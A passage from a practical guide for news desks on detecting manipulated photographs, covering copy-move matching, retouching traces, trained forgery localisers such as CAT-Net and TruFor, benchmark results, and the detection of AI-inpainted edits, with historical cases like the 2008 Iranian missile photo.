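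One pair of matching squares is weak evidence, because some of the millions of squares will look alike by chance. A second chance match can land anywhere in the frame, so the probability that it shares the first pair's displacement to within two pixels in each direction is 25 in 6.9 million, or about 1 in 276,000. There are 499,500 ways to pick two matches from 1,000, so a picture with 1,000 chance matches will contain about two such agreements by luck. Three matches will agree by luck in about one such picture in 460, and twenty will practically never agree by luck.

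This calculation assumes that the matches are independent, and often they are not. Squares one pixel apart share 240 of their 256 pixels, so a single resemblance can produce a cluster of pairs. Block methods therefore need a much higher minimum number of agreeing pairs than keypoint methods. Christlein and colleagues required 800 for Zernike moments and 4 for keypoints. Objects can also repeat at regular intervals. If the windows of a building are 120 pixels apart, hundreds of pairs will share the displacement (120, 0) in an authentic photograph.

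Rotating or scaling a copied area makes the displacement vary from point to point, a problem that Christlein, Riess and Angelopoulou (2010) describe in *On Rotation Invariance in Copy-Move Forgery Detection*. Suppose the forger enlarges the copy by 10%, so that the point (400, 900) moves to (1,600, 860) and (600, 900) moves to (1,820, 860). The displacements are (1,200, −40) and (1,220, −40), so a search for identical displacements would not group these two pairs of points. Both pairs fit the same rule, x′ = 1.1x + 1,160 and y′ = 1.1y − 130. To find such a rule, a program picks a few pairs at random, calculates the rule that fits them and counts how many other pairs fit it. It repeats this many times and keeps the rule that fits the most pairs.

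### False matches and missed copies

Christlein and colleagues tested the methods on 48 authentic photographs and 48 forgeries containing plain copies, with thresholds tuned to those pictures. Thirteen methods found every forgery, but Zernike matching also wrongly flagged 4 authentic pictures, and a method based on JPEG-style frequency coefficients wrongly flagged 13. SURF, the better keypoint method, found 43 forgeries and wrongly flagged 4 authentic pictures.

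Compression made the block methods much less useful. Several still caught over 90% of the forgeries at low JPEG quality, but the group's precision fell towards 50%. Because the set had equal numbers of forged and authentic pictures, a method that flagged everything would also have had 50% precision.

Windows, crowds, foliage and smoke all contain similar shapes. *Robust copy-move forgery detection by false alarms control* (Ehret, 2019) relies on similar objects in a real scene still differing in lighting, small physical details and sensor noise. The method compares small colour patches around keypoints and accepts a pair only if every part of the two patches agrees closely. It sets the tolerance from the number of comparisons, with a target of about one false alarm per 100 pictures. On a collection designed to include genuine look-alikes, it wrongly flagged 1% of the authentic pictures but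 found only 43% of the forgeries.

An examiner can apply the same idea by eye. Identical window frames are weak evidence of copying, but two windows with the same half-drawn curtain and the same reflection are suspicious. In a crowd, the strongest sign is a group of people who appear twice in the same poses and arrangement.

This check needs a good-quality copy of the picture, because heavy compression blurs the small differences between areas that merely look alike and adds differences between a copied area and its source. Social networks degrade authentic pictures every day, so a news desk can't treat a badly degraded image as suspicious in itself, as Ehret does on the grounds that phones now take good pictures.

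Misses have several common causes:

- **Flat areas.** A patch of clear sky or plain wall has no keypoints. Block matching can cover it, but often finds false matches there too.
- **Small copies.** Christlein and colleagues pasted three passengers onto the sea and saved the picture at JPEG quality 70. SURF found one of them. Zernike matching found all three but also marked parts of the sky.
- **Shrinking.** When the researchers reduced the pictures to half their width and height, every method did considerably worse, mainly because it missed more copies.
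- **Large changes in size.** Once a copy was more than about 9% larger or smaller than its source, only the keypoint methods still marked it acceptably.

Trained models have not solved these problems. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *MSN*, explain that standard image networks do not automatically recognise an object after rotation or scaling, so their model compares the picture with rotated and enlarged versions of itself. They also found that almost all the detectors they tried did worse on copies made with generative networks. Tabib, Tias and Tahmid (2026), in *Spectral Forensics of Diffusion Attention Graphs for Copy-Move Forgery Detection*, used an image generator's internal map of which parts of a picture resemble each other, and reached AUCs of 0.61 to 0.77 on four collections. Models that read both pictures and text are poor at noticing duplicated textures, so *Unlocking the Forgery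 Detection Potential of Vanilla MLLMs* (2025) adds block and keypoint matching to one.

If matching finds nothing, an examiner can say only that the software found no copied area of a size and texture it can detect in a file of that quality. The image may still contain a piece pasted from another photograph or an area that an AI tool filled with new content. In November 2026 The Quint found that two pictures falsely linked to a rally in New Delhi had been made or edited with OpenAI's tools, and matching is the wrong test for such pictures.

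### The fourth missile

In July 2008 Sepah News, the media arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, released a photograph of four missiles rising together. Agence France-Presse distributed it, and several newspapers ran it on their front pages. An analysis by the *New York Times*, quoted by The Nation, found that the second missile from the right appeared to combine parts of two others. The smoke matched near the ground and just behind the missile, except for a small black dot in the exhaust. A *Times* caption reproduced in CBS News' *In An Iranian Image, A Missile Too Many* identifies two major sections that closely replicate other parts of the frame.

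The matching pairs of areas in the picture fall into two groups with different displacements. Both groups lead to the same missile, which is hard to explain as a coincidence. It also suggests that this missile is the copy, since a forger would more naturally build one missile from parts of two others than spread parts of one missile over two.

Hany Farid was more cautious in Scientific American's *Is That Iranian Missile Photo a Fake?*. The folds of smoke under the two missiles on the right looked alike, but their pixels did not line up exactly. He thought JPEG compression could have caused the differences, or missiles of the same type might produce very similar plumes. The fourth missile could also have been a real missile pasted in from a separate launch. He still called the picture almost certainly doctored.

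The picture editors at the *Times* tested the idea by cloning the extra missile themselves, which they did easily, according to KPBS (2008). The Associated Press then distributed a nearly identical picture from the same source. It showed a vehicle on the ground, with a missile still on its back, where the fourth missile had been. The matching smoke revealed the copying, but only the second picture showed what the copied area had covered.

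### Which area is the source and which is the copy

Matching finds two similar areas but doesn't show which is the original. Only the copy is altered, so if a picture of a protest shows the same violent act twice, one of them may have happened. An examiner who calls both areas fake could be denying a real event, and one who marks only the copy might not notice that it came from the same picture. Anything hidden lies under the copy, so comparing that area with other photographs of the scene may show what was covered.

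Barni, Phan and Tondi (2019), in *Copy Move Source-Target Disambiguation through Multi-Branch CNNs*, distinguish the source area from its copy using the fact that resizing and rotation cannot be fully undone. Suppose a row of source pixels has the values 10, 30, 10, 30, and the edit shifts it by half a pixel. Each new pixel is the average of two neighbouring source pixels, so the copy has the values 20, 20, 20. Repeating the edit on the source gives the copy exactly, but reversing it on the copy gives more 20s, not the original row. One neural network compares the two directions, and a second examines the edges, where an editor often blends the pasted piece into its surroundings.

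With both matching areas already marked, the system correctly identified which was the copy in 97 to 98% of the researchers' own artificial forgeries and in 92% of a larger artificial set from another team. On two collections of more realistic forgeries, it was right 76% and 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Plain shifts by whole pixels are the hardest case because they involve no averaging. On these, the first network did no better than chance, and the system had to rely on the edges. If the photographer can provide reference pictures, the sensor fingerprint offers another check, since the source still matches it and the copy does not.

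*Can Image Splicing and Copy-Move Forgery Be Detected by the Same Model?* (Nandi and Natarajan, 2026) presents Forensim, a model that detects both kinds of forgery and labels each pixel as untouched, source or copy. One part of the model compares every patch with every other patch. It gives less weight to matches between close neighbours and more to pairs in which each patch is the other's best match. Another part looks for signs of alteration, which helps to separate a copy from a natural look-alike. For training and testing, Nandi and Natarajan made 200,000 forgeries by copying objects to plausible places in the same picture, and added 100,000 authentic pictures.

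On the test part of that collection, 65% of the pixels that Forensim marked as copied were correct, and it found 53% of all copied pixels. For source pixels, the figures were 55% and 42%. For whole pictures, precision was 75% and recall 77%, slightly better than the 72% and 75% of TruFor, a general localiser. But if the test part has the same mix of two forgeries to one authentic picture, Forensim wrongly flagged about half of the authentic ones.

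The published F1 scores also do not match the precision and recall. For copied pixels, a precision of 65% and a recall of 53% give an F1 of about 0.58, but the paper lists 0.54. Nandi and Natarajan report that Forensim still makes errors on repetitive structures. In their tests, it also reduced images to at most 512 pixels, a size at which a copied object 40 pixels wide in a 4,032-pixel phone photograph would be about 5 pixels wide. An examiner can use Forensim to find areas to check, but should confirm any match at full size.

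### Traces of retouching

Retouching usually leaves no second area to point at, so the examiner has to look for side effects of the tool.

**Resampling** happens when software resizes or rotates part of an image and has to calculate new pixels. If it doubles the size of the row 100, 140, 120, the result is 100, 120, 140, 130, 120, where every second value is the exact average of its neighbours. A detector predicts each pixel from those around it and checks whether the errors rise and fall at regular intervals. Böhme and Kirchner warn that JPEG blocks also produce a regular pattern, repeating every eight pixels, which analysts have to tell apart from resampling. Shrinking an area a lot or rotating it by exactly 90 degrees leaves no such trace.

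**Median filtering** removes specks by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. With a three-pixel window, the row 12, 15, 90, 14, 13, 16 becomes 15, 15, 14, 14, leaving out the two end pixels. The filter removes the 90 and often leaves neighbouring pixels with exactly the same value. A detector can count these repeats, but flat or overexposed areas also contain them, and JPEG compression disturbs them. A forger can also use the filter to hide resampling, because it disrupts the regular pattern of averaged pixels that resampling leaves.

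**Healing brushes** copy texture from elsewhere and adjust its brightness and colour to the new surroundings. A row of pixels with values 50, 54, 49 might become 80, 84, 79, but the differences between neighbouring pixels stay at +4 and −5. Ehret's method compares these differences, so it can handle an even change in brightness. It fails when the change varies across the patch, which is common with healing brushes. Small repairs may also contain no keypoints.

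**Contrast changes** leave gaps and peaks in the number of pixels at each brightness level. Böhme and Kirchner describe a detector that measures how jagged these counts are, and note that JPEG compression smooths them and makes the change harder to find.

**Skin smoothing** averages away both pores and noise, so a smoothed cheek looks unusually clean on a noise map, as does a cheek that is slightly out of focus.

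All of these traces also occur in pictures that nobody meant to falsify:

| Trace | Ordinary causes | When to ask the photographer |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Resizing for a website, straightening a horizon, digital zoom | Only one object shows it |
| Median filtering | Removing noise or specks | It stops at the outline of one object |
| Small copied or healed patches | Removing sensor dust | The patch covers something in the scene |
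| Contrast change | Toning for print, automatic brightening of faces and shadows on phones | One person is much darker or lighter than the light in the scene explains |
| Smooth skin | Noise reduction, portrait and beauty modes, soft focus | One face is smoother than others at the same distance and in the same light |

A phone can apply some of these effects to only part of a picture, so even a local trace doesn't prove that a person made the edit. Ehret notes that seamless blending is routine in Photoshop and popular phone apps, and that people mostly use it for aesthetic reasons.

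An innocent explanation for copied areas can fail. In August 2006, Reuters distributed a photograph by the freelancer Adnan Hajj of smoke over Beirut after an Israeli air raid. Charles Johnson, who ran the blog Little Green Footballs, noticed repeating patterns in the smoke and buildings that appeared twice. He concluded that someone had almost certainly used Photoshop's clone tool, according to Popular Photography's *Reuters Pulls Doctored Photo* (2008). Hajj denied deliberate manipulation and said he had been trying to remove dust marks, according to The New York Sun's *Reuters Yanks Doctored Photograph*.

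Removing dust can leave the same kind of trace, but it affects a few small spots and doesn't change the scene. The smoke was lighter and less intense in the unaltered picture, according to Utah Public Radio's *Reuters Retracts Altered Beirut Photo* (2006). Reuters then found a second altered picture, in which an Israeli jet appeared to release three flares instead of one, and withdrew all 920 of Hajj's photographs from its database.

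## Run a trained localiser on a suspected splice

Copy-move matching cannot find a piece pasted from another photograph. Compression and noise tests sometimes can, but each looks for a single trace. A trained localiser combines many weak traces and marks the pixels it classifies as altered. One such localiser, *TruFor*, takes about 1.2 seconds to process a 3.2-megapixel picture on a professional graphics card.

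### How a localiser learns

Developers train a localiser on altered pictures, each paired with a mask. A mask is a black-and-white image of the same size that shows which pixels someone changed. For every pixel, the localiser outputs a number p between 0 and 1, where 1 means altered. The training program compares these numbers with the mask and adjusts the localiser to reduce the error.

Most pixels in a typical forgery are authentic, so a model that marks nothing would be right about most of the image. Kwon and colleagues, who built the localiser CAT-Net, therefore gave altered pixels five times the weight of authentic ones in training. If p is the model's estimated probability that a pixel is altered, the penalty is −5 × ln(p) for an altered pixel and −ln(1 − p) for an authentic one. When p is 0.1, the penalty is 11.5 for an altered pixel and 0.1 for an authentic one.

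Real forgeries rarely come with exact masks, so developers make their own forgeries. Kwon and colleagues made 200,000 splices with software that cut objects out of everyday photographs, rotated and resized them, pasted them at random positions in other photographs and saved the results as JPEGs. They left the edges unblurred because the network might otherwise have learned to detect blur instead of splices.

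A model can also learn to rely on a picture's content instead of its editing traces. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Model the Artifacts Explicitly?*, point out that altered and authentic pictures differ in both. If most pasted objects in the training set were people, for example, a model might learn to mark people. Many localisers therefore have one branch for the visible picture and another that suppresses the content and keeps the low-level traces.

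Zhu and colleagues add an earlier training stage, in which the model sees two pictures and learns to tell whether one is an edit of the other. They collected 45,546 groups of pictures for this, each containing at least one authentic photograph and edited versions of it. Some pairs, such as two different edits of one photograph, look alike although neither is an edit of the other, so the model cannot rely on resemblance alone. With this stage, a localiser averaged 0.59 on five unfamiliar collections, compared with 0.53 without it.

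### Two forerunners

*ManTra-Net* (Wu, AbdAlmageed and Natarajan, 2019) presents a single network for detecting many kinds of forgery. One part of it learned to distinguish 385 types of manipulation, according to *DocQT* (2026), a paper on forged documents. Another part measures how far each place in the picture departs from its surroundings. For example, a feature with the value 2.0 looks suspicious where the surrounding average is 0.5 and the typical spread is 0.5, because it lies three spreads above the average. JPEG compression weakens the method because, according to Kwon and colleagues, ManTra-Net treats compression as one of the manipulations.

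*Noiseprint* (2018) needs no forgeries for training. Its network learns to suppress the scene and produce a noise pattern that reflects the camera model's processing. Unlike a sensor fingerprint, a noiseprint can be extracted from the suspect picture alone, and a splice is sometimes visible in it to the naked eye. In *Camera-based Image Forgery Localization using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cozzolino and Verdoliva (2018) found that Noiseprint located forgeries better than the sensor-fingerprint method they compared it with.

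### CAT-Net and compression traces

CAT-Net automates the search for the gaps that two JPEG saves leave in an area's coefficients.

1. **Read the file in two ways.** One branch takes the visible colours. The other takes the brightness coefficients and rounding steps stored in the JPEG.
2. **Sort the coefficients by size.** An ordinary image network treats every position alike, but neighbouring coefficients describe different ripples. CAT-Net therefore spreads them over 21 layers, one for each size from 0 to 20, ignoring the sign and counting anything larger as 20. A coefficient of −5 puts a 1 in layer 5 and a 0 in all the others. At a frequency saved with a step of 5 and then 3, layers 1, 4, 6 and 9 are nearly empty in the background but not in a pasted figure.
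3. **Compare like with like.** The same ripple recurs every eight pixels, so the filters in this branch compare positions eight pixels apart.
4. **Combine the branches.** The network merges both sets of findings and outputs a map with one value per pixel.

Before showing this network any forgeries, Kwon and colleagues trained the compression branch on about a million JPEGs that had been saved once or twice, with 1,120 different quantisation tables. The branch learned to distinguish files saved once from files saved twice with 93.9% accuracy. Four networks given ordinary pixels labelled every file as saved once.

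On GRIP, a set of careful copy-move forgeries, CAT-Net reached an F1 of 0.76 with the early training, 0.25 without it and 0.09 with the colour branch alone. On CoMoFoD, whose source pictures had not been saved as JPEGs before editing, it reached only 0.14. All these scores are generous, because each one uses either the map or its inverse, whichever fits the true mask better. An examiner has no mask and has to work out which side of the boundary is foreign.

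Because CAT-Net reads the stored coefficients, the examiner should give it the received file and not a crop or screenshot.

### TruFor and its learned fingerprint

TruFor combines the visible picture with an improved noiseprint. Its developers trained the noiseprint network on 24,757 unaltered photographs from 1,475 camera models. The network learns to give similar patterns to 64-by-64-pixel patches that share a camera model, a position in the frame and an editing history, and different patterns to all others. The histories are 512 combinations of resizing, compression and changes in brightness or contrast. A face that someone shrank before pasting can therefore stand out even if both photographs came from the same camera.

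For each patch, the training penalty is:

L = −ln(sum of e^(−d) over matching patches / sum of e^(−d) over all other patches)

Here d is the squared difference between two noise patterns. If d is 0.5 for one matching patch and 2 and 3 for two non-matching ones, the penalty is 0.27. If training raises d for the non-matching patches to 5 and 6, the penalty falls to 0.015.

A second network then receives the picture and its fingerprint and learns to draw an anomaly map from forgeries with masks. But authentic areas can have unusual statistics too, so TruFor also estimates how far to trust the map at each pixel. With g = 1 for an altered pixel and g = 0 for an authentic one, and a for the anomaly value, the target for this confidence map is:

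t = (1 − g)(1 − a) + g × a

For an anomaly value of 0.9, the target confidence is 0.9 if the pixel is altered and 0.1 if it is authentic. TruFor uses the confidence values as weights when it summarises the anomaly map. If four equal areas have anomaly values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their plain average is 0.3. With a confidence of 0.1 in the suspicious area and 0.9 elsewhere, the weighted average is 0.13. A small classifier turns eight summary figures of this kind into one overall score.

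That score is more useful than the map for deciding whether a picture was altered at all. At a threshold of 0.5, it correctly passed 91% of authentic pictures and flagged 66% of altered ones, averaged over seven test collections. When the developers instead judged each picture by the brightest spot on its map, they flagged 97% of altered pictures but also 89% of authentic ones. CAT-Net, judged by its brightest spot, flagged 58% of authentic pictures.

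### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

Those averages hide large differences between kinds of edit. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GIFTBench*, made 115,013 altered pictures from a collection of labelled scenes, used 103,319 for training and kept 11,694 for testing. No source photograph appears in both parts. A vision-language model planned most edits, editing software carried them out, and people checked the results. Each picture has a label on four axes:

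- **Source of the edit:** splicing, copy-move, removal or AI editing.
- **Target:** a whole object, a component of one, or the background.
- **Operation:** adding, removing or replacing something.
- **Composition:** a single edit, an edit whose edge an AI tool has repainted, or two to four edits in one picture.

Dou and colleagues trained several localisers on one kind of edit at a time and tested them on the others. These are TruFor's F1 scores for the source of the edit:

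| Trained on | Tested on splicing | Copy-move | Removal | AI editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Copy-move | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Removal | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| AI editing | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

Every score above 0.7 is for a kind of edit that the model had trained on. Scores also drop unevenly on the other axes. After training on edited objects, TruFor scored 0.71 on edited backgrounds, but after training on backgrounds it scored 0.43 on objects. Background edits tend to be larger and have weaker edges, so a model trained on them may learn little about the outline of a pasted person.

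Blending and multiple edits also made the task harder. After training on single edits, TruFor's score fell from 0.88 to 0.81 when an AI tool had repainted the edge, and from 0.82 to 0.67 when a picture contained several edits. Finding one altered area therefore doesn't mean the rest of the picture is intact.

### Results on outside collections

Dou and colleagues also tested localisers on twelve collections made by other teams. The table compares two TruFor models, one trained on GIFTBench and the other on the mixture of older forgeries that Kwon and colleagues assembled. The table omits IMD2020 because the older mixture includes it. AutoSplice, CocoGlide and BR-Gen contain AI edits, while T-IC13 and OSTF contain altered text.

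| Collection | Trained on older forgeries | Trained on GIFTBench |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 0.876 | 0.801 |
| CASIA v1 | 0.821 | 0.642 |
| MISD | 0.772 | 0.763 |
| DDL | 0.596 | 0.533 |
| Coverage | 0.483 | 0.344 |
| AutoSplice | 0.327 | 0.917 |
| NIST16 | 0.301 | 0.164 |
| CocoGlide | 0.283 | 0.603 |
| T-IC13 | 0.259 | 0.527 |
| OSTF | 0.218 | 0.368 |
| BR-Gen | 0.078 | 0.574 |
| Average | 0.456 | 0.567 |

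Broader training raised TruFor's average score by 24%, and those of three other designs by 3% to 25%. Most of TruFor's gain came from AI edits and altered text. Its scores fell on all six of the other collections, including CASIA v1. The older training mixture has an advantage on CASIA v1 because it contains the closely related CASIA v2. A newer model is therefore not necessarily better for an ordinary Photoshop splice.

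Dou and colleagues' own localiser, ForenScope, also performs unevenly. It had the highest average score of the models they trained on GIFTBench, but scored 0.55 on Columbia, where TruFor scored 0.80.

A published score also applies only to the trained copy that was tested, not to every copy of the same design. The TruFor paper reports 0.52 on CocoGlide and 0.40 on NIST16, well above the 0.28 and 0.30 in the table, although both copies were trained on largely the same forgeries. A news desk should record the exact version it runs.

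### Unfamiliar edits mostly go unmarked

Dou and colleagues found that scores fell mainly because the models missed altered pixels. False marks elsewhere in the same pictures stayed rare. Some misses were partial. Models trained on removals tended to miss the middle of an altered area, while models trained on replacements tended to miss its edge. The localisation scores leave out authentic pictures, so these findings do not contradict the bright spots that TruFor's developers found on authentic ones.

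Localisers also score lower on edits made with newer AI tools than those they were trained on. *Bridging the Micro-Macro Gap* (Liang and Sheng, 2026) compared localisers trained on edits from one image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. TruFor scored 0.76 on edits from that generator, 0.32 on those from the later SDXL and 0.12 on those from Flux.1. The paper's own model scored higher but also fell, from 0.81 to 0.24.

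A localiser can also perform worse when the kind of photograph changes, even if the editing tool stays the same. Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization*, built a collection of 530,640 pictures from everyday photographs and news photographs published by *USA Today*, the *Washington Post*, the BBC and the *Guardian*. They applied eleven AI editing techniques and kept some of them out of training. The table gives the pixel-level AUC of one localiser, MMFusion.

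| Trained on | Tested on | Familiar techniques | New techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| News photographs | News photographs | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| News photographs | Everyday photographs | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Everyday photographs | Everyday photographs | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Everyday photographs | News photographs | 0.89 | 0.57 |

The last row applies to a news desk that uses a localiser trained on everyday photographs, and if the editing tool is new, the result is barely better than chance. Nichols and colleagues also tried established methods for making models work on new kinds of pictures, but none helped consistently.

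They also found that large edits were no easier to detect. Models leaned towards calling pixels authentic, so they recovered only a small share of a large altered area, although the pixels they did mark were usually altered. Realism made little difference either. People rated the realism of a sample of edits, and the detectors' AUCs for realistic and unrealistic ones usually differed by less than two percentage points. A localiser can miss an edit that any reader would notice, so its failure to flag anything does not outweigh a visible fault.

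### How to read a heat map

Localisers usually display their map as colours laid over the picture. TruFor's developers advise checking the overall score first and discarding the map if the score points to an authentic picture, because the map's bright areas are then only random irregularities. If the score is high, the examiner can look at the shape and position of each mark.

| What the map shows | What may have caused it | What to do next |
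|---|---|---|
| A compact mark on one person, sign or object | A splice, a caption, a blurred number plate, or an object that simply attracts attention | Ask what the change would achieve, then test that area for compression gaps, a second block grid or a missing sensor fingerprint |
| A ring around an object | An edit whose middle the model missed, or a sharp edge against a plain background | Compare it with other edges that are equally sharp |
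| Specks over water, foliage or lettering | Fine detail that hides the camera's noise pattern | Disregard them unless they gather on one object |
| A haze over sky, a plain wall or dark clothing | Too little texture to carry a clear pattern | Check the confidence map and look for support from another test |
| Everything marked except one figure | A foreign figure, which the model has taken for the original | Treat the figure as the suspect area |

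The clearest difference between a useful mark and noise is that a useful mark suggests an edit someone had a plausible reason to make. If a mark covers a weapon in a man's hand and stops at the weapon's outline, the examiner can test the specific claim that someone added the weapon. Specks spread over a lake and a row of trees give the examiner no such claim to test.

An object-shaped mark is still not proof of a splice. These models tend to draw object-like shapes because developers train them on masks of pasted objects. Liang and Sheng warn that models that rely on the meaning of a scene can respond strongly to striking but authentic areas. The TruFor paper reports that rival localisers marked important or highly saturated areas in authentic pictures.

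The confidence map can also be wrong. The TruFor paper includes a failure in which the model correctly marked an altered area but the map gave it low confidence, possibly because the area was very uniform. Low confidence is a reason to look for other evidence, not to dismiss the marked area.

Running a second localiser helps if it relies on a different trace. If CAT-Net and TruFor mark the same area, that is stronger evidence than two runs of one program. But their developers trained them on largely the same forgeries, so they can make the same mistakes. A compression test that the examiner can explain step by step is better support than a second localiser.

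### Why a clean map is weak evidence

Suppose again that 10 of every 100 pictures reaching a desk are altered. At the rates its developers measured, TruFor's score flags about 7 of the altered pictures and 8 of the authentic ones. It passes the other 3 altered and 82 authentic pictures, so about 4% of the pictures that pass are altered, down from 10%.

That improvement depends on the model having been trained on similar edits. Suppose 10 of 100 pictures have been altered in an unfamiliar way. If the model catches only 1 of them and wrongly flags the same 9% of authentic pictures, it passes 9 altered and 82 authentic ones. About 10% of the passed pictures are altered, roughly the same share as before the test, so the examiner learns almost nothing from a pass.

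The GIFTBench scores also don't cover very small edits, because Dou and colleagues discarded any edit that covered less than 0.5% of the picture. In a 12-megapixel photograph, that is 60,000 pixels, or a square about 245 pixels wide. A changed digit on a number plate or a shadow on a lip can be smaller. A clean result is even weaker evidence of authenticity if a platform has processed the picture. TruFor's accuracy at telling altered pictures from authentic ones fell from 90.5% to 67.5% when its developers shrank and recompressed their test pictures.

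If the localiser marks nothing in the file, the examiner can report that, name the version used, and say how often that version catches edits of the suspected kind.

### Localisers that write explanations

Some recent localisers also give a verdict in words. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, combines a language model that can read pictures with SAM2, a program that outlines objects. The language model answers a question about the picture and produces signals that guide where SAM2 draws the mask. The team trained it on 12.5 million samples and reports the best results on nine localisation tests.

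The localiser's sentences amount to a yes or no on whether the picture was altered. For training, the team paired each question with a stock answer chosen by whether the picture was altered, such as "Yes, signs of human tampering can be observed in the image." These answers name no area, object or trace. The mask adds a location, but it depends on signals from the same language model, so agreement between the mask and the sentence is not independent confirmation.

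Other models give longer explanations, which can be more persuasive without being more accurate. FakeShield detects and localises edits and explains its findings in writing. When Dou and colleagues tested it without retraining it on their pictures, its F1 was 0.60 on splices, 0.30 on AI edits, 0.22 on copy-move and 0.16 on removals. On the last three, it usually failed to mark the altered area accurately, so an explanation based on its mask would often describe the wrong part of the picture. These scores measure the accuracy of the mask, not the reasoning. Even a model that marks the right face could give a reason, such as unnatural lighting, that played no part in its decision.

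Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Evidence Interaction for Localizing Open-Ended Image Forgeries*, tie each decision more closely to the picture, though in numbers and not in words. Their model treats its map as a hypothesis and proposes a revision. A separate part then scores the old and new versions against the same forensic features. The update for each pixel is:

new value = old value + A × (proposed value − old value)

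A is zero unless the evidence favours the proposed map, and it approaches 1 as that evidence gets stronger. If the old value is 0.2 and the proposed value is 0.8, an A of 0.5 gives a new value of 0.5, and an A of zero leaves the value at 0.2. The researchers added this check because a revision can recover a missed area or create a false one, and the model's own confidence does not reliably show which has happened. The scoring part is also a trained network, so its scores can also be wrong on unfamiliar edits.

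A news desk can check any written explanation by giving the program, in separate sessions, two versions of a picture whose history the desk knows, such as the calm and crying photographs of Nekima Levy Armstrong. If the program describes the same "unnatural" features in both faces, its explanation does not come from the edit. The desk can also crop the supposedly altered area out of the suspect picture and ask again. If the program still reports a fault in the missing face, it is producing plausible text, and the desk should not quote it as a finding.

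## Judge pictures that an AI editor has rewritten in full

A localiser looks for an area whose traces differ from those around it. Many AI editors rewrite the whole picture to change one part of it, so the original traces around the change disappear too. Whole-image detectors, which give one score for the entire picture, can often flag such a file. However, they tend to miss AI edits that leave the rest of the photograph intact, so an examiner needs both kinds of tool.

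### How an AI editor changes one area

Suppose someone selects a protester's blank sign and asks an AI editor to write a slogan on it. Filling a selected area with generated content is known as inpainting, and most current tools do it by latent diffusion, in three steps:

1. **Encode.** A neural network called the encoder compresses the picture. In Stable Diffusion, an open model, each block of 8 by 8 pixels becomes four numbers. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, and its compressed form has 16,384.
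2. **Generate.** The model starts from random noise in the selected area and removes the noise in small steps, guided by the text request and the rest of the picture.
3. **Decode.** A second network, the decoder, turns all the numbers back into pixels, including those for areas that the user did not select.

The compressed form is too small to hold sensor noise, which varies unpredictably from pixel to pixel. The decoder learns to keep its average error small, so where it lacks information it tends to return the average of the plausible values. For example, if the brightness of a brick wall has a variance of 409, with 400 from the bricks and 9 from noise, a decoder that recovers only the bricks returns a variance of 400. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) derives this loss and confirms it on real photographs. In the paper's edited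 pictures, 43% of the total change in pixel values lay outside the area selected for editing.

Some products add a fourth step and put the original pixels back outside the selected area:

final pixel = M × generated pixel + (1 − M) × original pixel

M is 1 inside the selected area and 0 outside it. The same request can therefore produce two kinds of file:

| Pixel | Original photograph | Fully regenerated edit | Spliced edit |
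|---|---|---|---|
| On the sign | 240 | 60 | 60 |
| On the wall | 123 | 120 | 123 |
| Next to it on the wall | 118 | 120 | 118 |

Photoshop's generative tool splices in its edits and softens the border over a few pixels (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2024, *TGIF*). Chatbots often regenerate the whole picture by default (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*).

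A fully regenerated edit also has the editor's output size. Stable Diffusion 2 works at 512 by 512 pixels, and the newer models in the *TGIF* tests work at up to 1,024 pixels a side, far below the 4,032 pixels of a phone photograph. But a platform may have shrunk an authentic picture to a similar size.

### Localisers on the two kinds of edit

To compare the two kinds directly, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) made 271,788 edited pictures from 3,124 photographs for *TGIF2*. They used Stable Diffusion 2, its successor SDXL, Adobe Firefly and three versions of FLUX.1, a newer open model. Some edits replaced an object with a generated one of the same kind, such as a cat with another cat, and others refilled a randomly placed rectangle. Where the tool allowed it, they saved both a spliced and a fully regenerated version.

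The table gives the average F1 scores of the best three of the eight localisers tested, and the scores of two of those three after retraining on fully regenerated edits.

| Localiser | Spliced edits | Fully regenerated edits | Regenerated edits, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 | Not retrained |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.74 |

The other five scored 0.18 or less even on spliced edits. CAT-Net compares the compression history of different areas, so it does well as long as the original pixels surround the generated ones. After full regeneration, the whole frame has the same recent history.

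Retraining a localiser helps mainly with the generators it was trained on. Mareen and colleagues measured this with intersection over union, which is the area covered by both the localiser's mask and the true mask, divided by the area covered by either. TruFor, retrained only on FLUX.1 object edits, scored 0.70 to 0.83 on object edits from the three FLUX.1 versions, 0.14 on those from SDXL and 0.07 on those from Stable Diffusion 2. An examiner seldom knows which generator made a suspect picture, so a retrained localiser's score is of little use unless its training covered many generators.

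Retraining can also lead a detector to mark the wrong regions. One version of TruFor, retrained on object edits, correctly marked a generated tennis racket. When the generator instead changed a sign in the background of the same photograph, TruFor still marked the racket. The training set contained no rackets, so the model had probably learned to favour prominent objects. Adding randomly placed edits to the training set reduced this bias.

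The high scores for spliced edits apply to files that have not been recompressed. When Mareen and colleagues saved spliced edits from Stable Diffusion 2 as JPEGs at quality 80 in the 2024 tests, CAT-Net's score fell from 0.87 to 0.05 and TruFor's from 0.83 to 0.32. TruFor's score on Photoshop edits fell from 0.79 to 0.44. A localiser can therefore miss a spliced edit almost as completely as a regenerated one after one ordinary JPEG save.

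### Whole-image detectors on regenerated edits

Whole-image detectors do much better on regenerated edits. Mareen and colleagues tested 17, and 11 had an AUC above 0.8 on edits from Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL or both. Only four stayed above 0.8 on all the FLUX.1 edits. B-Free, one of the strongest, had an AUC of 1.00 on object edits from the two older models and 0.85 to 0.88 on those from FLUX.1.

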